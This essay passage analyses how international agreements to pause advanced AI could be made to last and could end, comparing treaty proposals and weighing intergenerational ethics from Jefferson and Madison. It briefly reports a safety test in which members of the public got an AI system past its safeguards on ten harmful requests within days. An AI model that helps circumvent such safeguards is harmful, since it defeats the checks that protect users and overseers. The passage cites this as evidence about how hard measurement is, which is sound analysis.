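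Withdrawal clauses let a country that has waited long enough escape an unwanted extension, but they also let a country leave early. Many security treaties allow withdrawal only if "extraordinary events" have put a country's supreme interests at risk. Generational turnover would hardly qualify, since births and deaths are ordinary. It wouldn't count under the general law of treaties either, because, as Finke notes, the Vienna Convention excuses a country for a fundamental change in circumstances only if the parties didn't foresee the change. But under the usual wording of these withdrawal clauses, the country that wants to leave decides for itself whether events are extraordinary.

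Politics is often a stronger barrier to leaving an agreement than the law. Galbraith (2018) observed that US presidents could legally take the country out of most major agreements but had rarely done so. Notice periods strengthen the political barrier by giving opponents of withdrawal time to act. The Paris Agreement on climate change allowed no withdrawal for three years and then required a year's notice. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave, but the exit took effect only in November 2020, the day after he lost an election. The United States rejoined within months under the next president, but began leaving again after Trump returned to office.

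### What a few years of commitment can buy

A notice period binds governments for only a short time. Clymo and Lanteri calculate the value of such short commitments in taxation in *Fiscal Policy with Limited-Time Commitment* (2019). In their model, governments pay for public services by taxing income from capital. Every government would like to promise low taxes so that people invest, and then raise taxes once the investments exist. Investors foresee this and invest less.

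If no government can bind its successors, the tax rate settles at 79%, compared with 67% if the first government could bind them all forever. (Both rates are high because the model has no other tax.) The average household loses as much as it would from a permanent 9.3% cut in consumption. Clymo and Lanteri then let each government fix public spending a year ahead, so that it inherits this year's budget and chooses next year's. This cuts the loss by more than a third, to 5.8%. Two years of commitment cut it to 4.4%, and three years cut it by two-thirds, to 3.1%.

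A short commitment works well in this model because investors care most about taxes in the next few years. Its households also live forever, so there is no generational turnover. In a pause, by contrast, the date slips because of births, and the first year matters no more than the fifteenth.

We can test the idea in the eighty-year world, with the same 50% risk falling by 2% a year. Suppose each planner must decide some years ahead whether to launch, and nobody can reverse the decision. A planner who decides three years ahead counts only the people alive when she decides. By the launch they are all at least three years old, so their death rate is slightly higher than the whole population's, and she accepts slightly more risk.

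| Years of commitment | Share of loss recovered, taxation | Launch, eighty-year world | Share of signers' loss recovered, eighty-year world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | year 16.2 | 0% |
| 1 | 38% | year 15.8 | 16% |
| 2 | 53% | year 15.4 | 31% |
| 3 | 67% | year 14.9 | 44% |
| 5 | not calculated | year 14.1 | 67% |

Short commitments still help, but they must last five years rather than three to recover two-thirds of the loss. They do much less to solve the hold-up problem. If any change to the schedule needs three years' notice, the longtermists can demand an extension in year 17 instead of year 20.

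### An independent body

Governments could let a body of experts decide when to launch, as many let a central bank set interest rates. If the body were required to launch once the risk fell to a stated level, it could in principle resist pressure from both sides. Its members would keep applying the signers' threshold even after most of the population would prefer a different one.

Finke doubts that governments would accept this. They might weigh the dangers differently from the experts, for example by worrying more about mass unemployment, or be more or less cautious overall. A government that foresaw such disagreements would be less likely to sign.

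A precise mandate also needs a reliable measurement. Finke describes a safety test in which people spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system give harmful answers to ten requests, and nobody succeeded with all ten. When the challenge was opened to anyone, several people succeeded with all ten within five days. A body whose mandate relied on the first result would have approved the system too early.

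Turnover can affect the body through its appointments. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for an international ban on superintelligence, proposes such a body in *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. The agency's head would serve four years, renewable once, so a 20-year pause would have at least three heads. A council of governments would choose them and could dismiss them by a two-thirds vote. Each new set of governments could therefore appoint someone who shared its view of the right date. The agency's staff might also be slow to conclude that the world no longer needed a pause, since their jobs would depend on the pause continuing.

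### Money and chips

Strotz's savers joined clubs that penalized early spending, and governments could similarly put up a deposit that they would lose by breaking the schedule. In the eighty-year world, postponing the launch from year 11.3 to year 16.2 gains people an average of 2.4 years of life each. Even if we value a year of life at only one year of average income, the deposit would have to exceed 2.4 years of the world's income to deter the delay. A deposit also wouldn't deter a planner who adds up everyone's interests, because if the whole world postpones the launch, the money only moves from some people to others.

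Deposits make more sense between two governments, because one can collect what the other forfeits. But they would do little to discourage an early launch, because a government that launches expects either great wealth, which would make the deposit trivial, or a catastrophe that leaves nobody to collect it.

Control over computer chips is a better safeguard against an early launch. MIRI's draft agreement would require a country that withdraws to hand over its large clusters of AI chips or permanently disable them. MIRI also mentions stronger measures that the draft leaves out. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's data centres. Manufacturers could build chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences. Governments could also put the most important data centres in third countries, which could confiscate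 them.

These measures could make the hold-up problem worse. If a launch needs licences from several countries, any one country can prolong the pause by refusing. To protect the end date, the chips would have to unlock automatically when it arrived, even if one party had spent the last few years preparing to race.

### How AI proposals would end

Most proposals for slowing AI specify what developers must stop doing in much more detail than how the restrictions would end. Older treaties offer little guidance. Finke examined eight arms-control and environmental agreements, and none set criteria for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. Their exit terms mostly cover countries that want to leave before then.

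MIRI's draft agreement, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, has no end date. A country may leave if it decides that extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, but it must give 12 months' notice and surrender its chips. If it then tries to build superintelligence, the remaining countries may stop it, by military force as a last resort. MIRI left out any plan for resuming AI development because it thought agreeing on one would be another difficult step.

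A single country could block any amendment to the main text of MIRI's treaty. But the limits on computing power, which in practice determine what developers can build, would be much easier to change. A majority of the members voting on a 15-member council could raise or lower them, and since ten members make a quorum, six votes could be enough. A pause that looks permanent could therefore loosen gradually without any country withdrawing, although the council couldn't openly abandon the treaty's purpose.

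Finke recommends a five-year limit on the computing power used in training. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit, and these would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and social upheaval. If the parties couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the limit by two years or end it. After seven years, about a tenth of the world's population would have been born since the limit began, so generational turnover would have little effect unless a series of such agreements followed.

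Any party could leave Finke's agreement after four months' notice if extraordinary events occurred. Finke chose four months because that is the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre, and members would need to stay ahead of an outsider who started building one. MIRI wants a year's notice because inspectors would need time to make sure that the departing country could no longer build dangerous AI.

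The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do so safely, and strong public support for it. The public presumably means whoever is alive at the time, so the condition stays the same over the years but turnover can change the outcome. *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan by the campaign group ControlAI, aims to prevent superintelligence for 20 years while governments build international institutions and scientists learn to make advanced AI controllable. The 20 years are a goal for how long the restrictions should last, so a launch wouldn't become acceptable just because that time had passed.

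Some recent proposals are about slowing AI development rather than stopping it. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that more than 1,200 employees of AI companies, including senior executives, signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI development. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, stresses that they wanted the means to coordinate later and were not calling for a slowdown now. In September, state lawmakers behind three AI safety laws went further in a statement on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026). They urged the companies to pace development together until progress on safety had "demonstrably surpassed" the race to build more capable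 systems.

Amodei's outline of November 2026 includes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. The government could also block training it considered too risky, which might lengthen some waits. Less than 0.5% of the world's population is born in 90 days, so turnover would make almost no difference to a single wait.

| Proposal | Length | Who could end or extend it | On what ground |
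|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | unlimited | all parties together, or one party for itself with 12 months' notice | extraordinary events, for a party that leaves |
| Statement on Superintelligence | until conditions are met | no named decision-maker | scientific consensus and public support |
| *A Narrow Path* | 20 years | governments | institutions and science that keep AI under control |
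| Finke | 5 years, with a possible 2 more | the parties, or one party for itself with 4 months' notice | agreed safety conditions, or extraordinary events for a party that leaves |
| State lawmakers | until the condition is met | AI companies together | safety progress ahead of the race |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | no pause yet | governments, once they have the tools | a future need to slow down |
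| Amodei | 60 to 90 days for each much stronger model | government, by blocking risky training | results of tests and risk assessments |

None of these proposals guarantees existing people a launch on a fixed date. Someone who agreed to wait only because she expected a launch in year 20 would have little protection beyond any right her government had to withdraw. Even that right wouldn't help under MIRI's draft, because a country that withdrew would have to give up the means to launch.

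### Room for bad news

A schedule that nobody can change also prevents people from responding to what they learn. Suppose the signers in the eighty-year world fix an unbreakable launch date of year 11.3, when they expect the risk to be about 40%. When that year comes, researchers discover that the risk is really 80%, although it will keep falling by 2% a year. Planners who were free to reconsider would wait about 39 more years. Many signers would die during that wait, but the average signer would still gain about 111 years of expected life compared with launching on schedule.

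If there is no such surprise, the unbreakable date is worth 5.7 years to her. So if she thinks the chance of the bad news is more than about 5%, she should prefer a date her successors can change. Few people who work on AI could confidently put the chance of a mistake that large below that level.

Short commitments give up much less. Clymo and Lanteri compared governments that must fix next year's spending in advance with governments that can make it depend on events. When the need for spending changed rarely and the changes lasted, as in US data, the two did about equally well. When the need varied at random from year to year, flexibility was worth about 1% of consumption. Most discoveries about AI risk would probably be lasting changes, since a flaw in a safety method doesn't disappear the following year. This suggests that waiting a year to respond to good news might be tolerable, but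 waiting a year to respond to bad news would not be if the launch is due next month, because nobody can correct a failed launch afterward.

The parties could write down in advance which findings would move the date and by how much, so that the schedule would change in response to new evidence but not to births and deaths. But the evidence will often be ambiguous, and the people judging it may already want a different date. In year 11.3, planners who would like five more years for the sake of the newly born have a reason to treat a worrying test result as decisive.

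Some treaties deal with a similar temptation by requiring a country to get approval before it uses an escape clause. Longtermists who want a longer pause could likewise need the agreement of a panel that the other side helped to appoint, and those who want an early launch could need the agreement of a panel that the longtermists helped to appoint. Each extension could also have a maximum length, after which the longtermists would have to produce new evidence. These rules would make it harder to use weak evidence as an excuse. They would also slow the response to a real danger, so they would have to come with an emergency power to stop a launch for a few weeks, like the 30-day powers that MIRI gives the head of its agency.

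## Should people born during a pause be bound by it?

Any device strong enough to hold a schedule in place for decades also binds people who had no say in it. In a letter to James Madison dated 6 September 1789, Thomas Jefferson argued that one generation has no right to bind another.

### Nineteen years

Jefferson starts from the principle that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living". A usufruct is a right to use property and keep what it produces without depleting the property. It ends when the holder dies. Jefferson argues that if people could attach their debts to the land, they could consume in one lifetime what it would yield over several generations, and the land would in effect belong to the dead.

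To work out how long a generation's promises can last, Jefferson imagines people who all turn 21 on the same day and all die 34 years later. At 21 they could take on a debt lasting 34 years, but at 54 only a debt lasting one year. In a real population, people die and come of age every day, so Jefferson sets the limit at the point when most of the adults who made the promise are dead. He calculates this point from the French naturalist Buffon's table of the ages at which 23,994 people died. If people had those lifespans and the same number were born each year, half of the people over 21 at any time would be dead within 18 years and 8 months. Jefferson rounds this up and concludes that every law and constitution expires after 19 years, and that no debt can validly run for longer.

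Jefferson argued that the power to repeal an old law does not leave later generations free, because repeal is hard when representation is unequal, factions take over assemblies and bribery corrupts them. In 2006, for example, most members of the International Whaling Commission voted that its moratorium was no longer necessary, but it stayed in force.

In the letter's extreme example of what the rule would forbid, Louis XV's generation borrows from bankers in Genoa, pays nothing for 19 years, and promises 12⅝% a year forever after that, a rate high enough to make up for the missed interest at 5%. The borrowers spend the money on themselves and leave the payments to their successors, who in Jefferson's view owe nothing. A pause on AI is almost the reverse of this loan, since the people alive at the start bear most of the burden of waiting and later people get a safer launch. An early launch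 is more like the loan, because it gives old people their only chance of a much longer life but exposes young people, who could have waited for a lower risk, to the same danger.

### Madison's reply

*James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, dated 4 February 1790, responds to Jefferson's idea that the earth belongs to the living. Madison called the idea a great one but doubted that it would work in practice. He argued that if nature gave the earth to the living, it did so only in the earth's natural state. Improvements made by the dead "form a charge against the living who take the ...". Some debts also pay for things that benefit later generations, such as resisting an invasion, and may take longer to repay than the 19 years Jefferson proposed. Madison's test is that the living should not owe more than they received.

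Madison also expected expiry dates to cause instability. If a constitution lapsed before people agreed on a new one, the country would have no government. If property laws lapsed, those who gained from the old rules would fight those who wanted new ones. Property would lose value as the date approached, and shrewd speculators would profit at everyone else's expense.

Madison thinks silence can count as consent. Without that assumption, people who came of age after a law passed would not be bound by it until they expressly agreed. Even majority rule would be in doubt, because a majority's right to bind a minority rests on an earlier agreement that everyone is presumed to have accepted.

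### Ten years and forty years

In the eighty-year world, half the adults alive at the signing are dead after 29.5 years, so Jefferson's limit would now be about 30 years. It would probably be a few years longer for the real population, whose adults are younger on average. A 10-year pause is well within the limit, but a 40-year pause exceeds it by about a decade. Jefferson would have no objection to a 20-year pause that the people alive in year 20 chose to renew for another 20.

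Madison's test leads to a different answer. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 2% a year, and consider a baby born just before the agreed launch date. Waiting has lowered the risk she faces, a benefit we can measure in expected years of life. But launching on time may still be worse for her than waiting longer, because she would do best if the launch came near the end of her natural life, when the risk would be lower still.

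| | 10-year pause | 40-year pause |
|---|---|---|
| Adults at the signing who have died | 17% | 68% |
| Risk on the agreed date | 41% | 22% |
| Benefit of the wait to the newborn | 128 years | 388 years |
| Most she could lose by launching on time | 538 years | 330 years |

After 10 years, keeping to the date could cost her more than the wait has given her. After 40 years it can't, so Madison's argument for honouring the signers' terms is stronger for the longer pause, which is the one that breaks Jefferson's limit. (The comparison sets aside the fact that she would probably never have been born without the pause.)

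Silence is also better evidence of consent to a pause than to a launch. Someone who comes of age during a pause and dislikes it can object the next year, provided the rules let a majority change it, but if a launch kills people, they lose any chance to object. Madison's fear of a gap between one set of laws and the next is also more serious for AI, since a few weeks without a valid agreement might be long enough for somebody to launch.

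### Who loses when the date moves

If negotiators postpone the launch, the signers won't all have the same complaint. The table shows signers' remaining life expectancy at signing, by age group, assuming the launch is set for year 20 and could be postponed to year 40.

| Age at signing | Share of signers | Immediate launch | Launch in year 20 | Launch in year 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 50% | 700 | 953 | 1,128 |
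| 40 to 60 | 25% | 700 | 953 | 30 |
| Over 60 | 25% | 700 | 10 | 10 |

People who were between 40 and 60 at the signing have the strongest case for keeping the date. The pause was a good bargain for them only because it was due to end within their lifetimes. By year 20 they are between 60 and 80, and if the launch is delayed to year 40, they will all die before it, each losing about 923 years of expected life. They could reasonably say that they gave up an immediate launch in return for a promise to keep the date.

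Signers over 60 gave up more at the start, but a launch in year 20 comes too late to save any of them. A planner who adds up the remaining years of the living gives them no weight at that point. If they still have a claim, it must rest on the promise or on something they cared about besides their own survival. For example, one of them might have accepted the pause because her daughter would live to see it end.

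### Do we owe anything to people who died waiting?

One defense of such a claim is that a duty can outlast the person who held the matching right. The 2018 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* gives the example of a dying man, "Alfred Nobel", who asks his friend Barbara to promise that his fortune will fund a science prize. While he was alive, he had a right to have her keep the promise, and the reasons behind that right still apply to her after he dies, partly because everyone benefits if people can trust promises to be kept after their deaths.

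A bolder defence holds that breaking the promise harms the dead. *Posthumous Harm* (Heathwood, 2025) examines an argument that begins with a man whose friends betray him without his ever finding out. His experience is no different, but many people think something bad has happened to him. If harm doesn't have to be felt, perhaps an event after someone's death can harm them too, by frustrating what they wanted.

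Heathwood thinks this doesn't require changing the past. If a woman says today that she has smoked her last cigarette and then smokes another in five years, she makes her earlier statement false without causing anything to happen today. Similarly, if a government abandons the launch date in year 20, it makes it true that a signer who died in year 8 was waiting for something that would never come.

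The main objection is that nobody is left to harm. In *Are There Duties To The Dead?*, Ott considers a son who wonders whether he must keep running his late mother's laundromat, and argues that he can have no duty to her because she no longer exists. Some theories of rights lead to the same conclusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's current entry on justice between generations, the will theory holds that a person has a right only if she can exercise it, and the dead can't demand or waive anything.

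Old wishes may also lose their importance. Heathwood discusses a six-year-old boy who wants to spend his fiftieth birthday on a roller coaster. If he no longer wants to by then, hardly anyone would think he should go for the sake of his younger self. Those who think the wishes of the dead still count reply that he changed his mind, whereas a dead person never did. But if he had lost the wish through a blow to the head, we would still ignore it. A signer who died in year 8 also had no chance to reconsider. If she had met the grandchildren born after her death, she might have preferred to give them more time.

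Binding people born during a pause also raises a political worry. Lam argues in *Is it Moral to Respect the Wishes of the Dead* that following dead people's instructions about their wealth could produce an economy that suits a past aristocracy rather than the living majority. Control over when AI is launched would give dead signers far more power than any fortune.

One answer is that each generation has an interest in keeping its predecessors' bargains. The Conversation's *It's Remembrance Day so what do we owe the dead* suggests that we impose duties on our successors and, in return, carry out duties to those who came before us. If people in year 20 abandon the date, they will have trouble persuading anyone to accept another long wait. This gives them a reason to keep to the date even if the dead can't be harmed, but the reason is only as strong as the benefit living and future people get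 from reliable promises.

### Whose consent?

People born during a pause never agreed to it, but the launch that ends it raises a larger question about their consent. A launch in year 20 exposes them to a 33% risk of death on a date chosen by other people, many of whom will never face that risk.

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), Haggstrom compares AI developers to a taxi driver who wants to jump a rising bridge to save five minutes, at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Unlike the developers, the driver asks the passengers first. Haggstrom wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent to any launch of advanced AI.

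Informed consent as practiced in medicine is hard to apply to a decision that affects everyone. If each person had a veto, one refusal would stop the launch. Without vetoes, individuals couldn't opt out, so the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson objects to calling the result informed consent. Haggstrom therefore asks for collective consent through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it.

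After a long pause, turnover in the population can change whether a majority supports the launch. In year 20 of the eighty-year world, about a third of adults were too young to vote at the signing or not yet born. A surgeon wouldn't operate on a woman today just because her mother had agreed to it 20 years earlier. If consent matters because people have a say over risks to their own lives, someone should ask the people alive just before the launch.

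This requirement makes it much easier to keep waiting than to launch. Haggstrom cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who would accept a risk of up to 2% that AI wipes out humanity. If everyone took that view, the risk in our example wouldn't be low enough until about year 159. In the eighty-year world, all the signers would have died by then, and everyone who consented would have been born after the signing.

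Someone who dies during a pause may also complain that nobody asked her consent to keep waiting. Bostrom's comparison with surgery gives this complaint some force, because refusing treatment to a dying patient who wants it also needs a justification. But launching is like operating on everyone, including people who would rather take their chances without surgery, and they can't reverse it. That is a good reason to ask for more agreement before launching than before waiting another year, but it doesn't justify letting the majority extend the pause indefinitely without regard for the people who die.

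### Is drift a fault?

In the eighty-year world, a presentist planner's preferred date moves from year 11.3 to year 16.2 as people are born. Critics can object that a view is useless for guiding decisions that take decades if following it means abandoning earlier plans. Officials don't know which date to prepare for, and anyone who makes a concession in return for the earlier date is relying on a promise that the planner has no reason to expect her successors to keep.

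The critics can add that each extension may be best for most people alive at the time, yet a long series of extensions can leave almost everyone waiting until they die. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar worry among writers on intergenerational justice, that each generation takes a modest benefit for itself while the burdens on its successors accumulate.

Those who defend changing the policy as generations turn over can answer that governments are supposed to serve whoever is alive. A legislature elected in year 20 of a pause would be neglecting its own citizens if it ignored everyone under 20 because a previous legislature had never counted them. Few people would call a democracy irrational for changing its pension policy as its population ages, even if demographers saw the change coming. On this view, it would be more worrying if the planner's decisions didn't respond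 to the people born since the pause began.

Lloyd (2021), in *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, shows how even a perfectly moral person's duties might change predictably. A man married to an archaeologist is setting up a charitable foundation and wants it to support a museum of ancient Mesopotamia for her sake. A reliable oracle tells him that she will die in a few decades and that he will then marry a cancer researcher. He knows he will then have a strong reason to spend the foundation's money on cancer research. But he also has a reason now to write a charter he can't change, even though he expects to behave perfectly well in the future.

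If such a person can have good reasons to bind himself, a change of plan doesn't prove that either plan was wrong. But Lloyd points out that the man could promise his first wife that the money will always go to the museum. His later self would then have a new duty to keep his word, which could remove the inconsistency. Or he could reserve only part of the money and stay free to spend the rest.

Democratic governments honour treaties and repay debts that earlier voters took on. Britain finished repaying its First World War bonds in 2015, when almost nobody who had voted for the governments that issued them was alive. This practice weakens the argument that governments need answer only to the living, and a pacing compromise is the same kind of promise. A government in year 20 can give people born during the pause equal weight and still count the promise to the older signers as a strong reason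 to launch on time.

### An extension that everyone wants

Suppose in year 20 every living person wants to extend the pause by five years. In the eighty-year world, this can't happen through self-interest alone, because anyone about to turn 80 loses by waiting. But the old might put their grandchildren first. The surviving signers would then give up their claim to the original date, and only signers who have died could still have a complaint.

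Critics of drift could appeal to Barbara's promise. She has a reason to set up the prize even if everyone alive would rather spend the money on something else. If promises to the dead lapsed as soon as everyone alive wanted them to, people would have less reason to rely on such promises.

However, setting up a prize only costs money. Launching on time would impose a one-in-three risk of death on more than eight billion people who have all refused it, and no promise to the dead could plausibly justify that. The signer who accepted the pause for her daughter's sake would have even less reason to complain, because her daughter is one of the people asking for the delay. The people in year 20 should take the extra five years. They can also admit that the signers deserved a warning in year 0 that the pause might be extended, since some of them might have refused to wait without a firm date.

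Unanimity makes this an easy case for people who think governments should answer to the living. The 20-year extension is harder, because three-quarters of the population would gain about 175 years each while a quarter would lose about 923. The losers are alive, they haven't released anyone from the promise, and most of them can show they would have been better off refusing the pause than accepting it without a reliable end date. A majority vote doesn't cancel their claim, so supporters of the extension would need a reason for delay that the older signers had accepted in advance, such as evidence that the launch was much more dangerous than anyone had expected.
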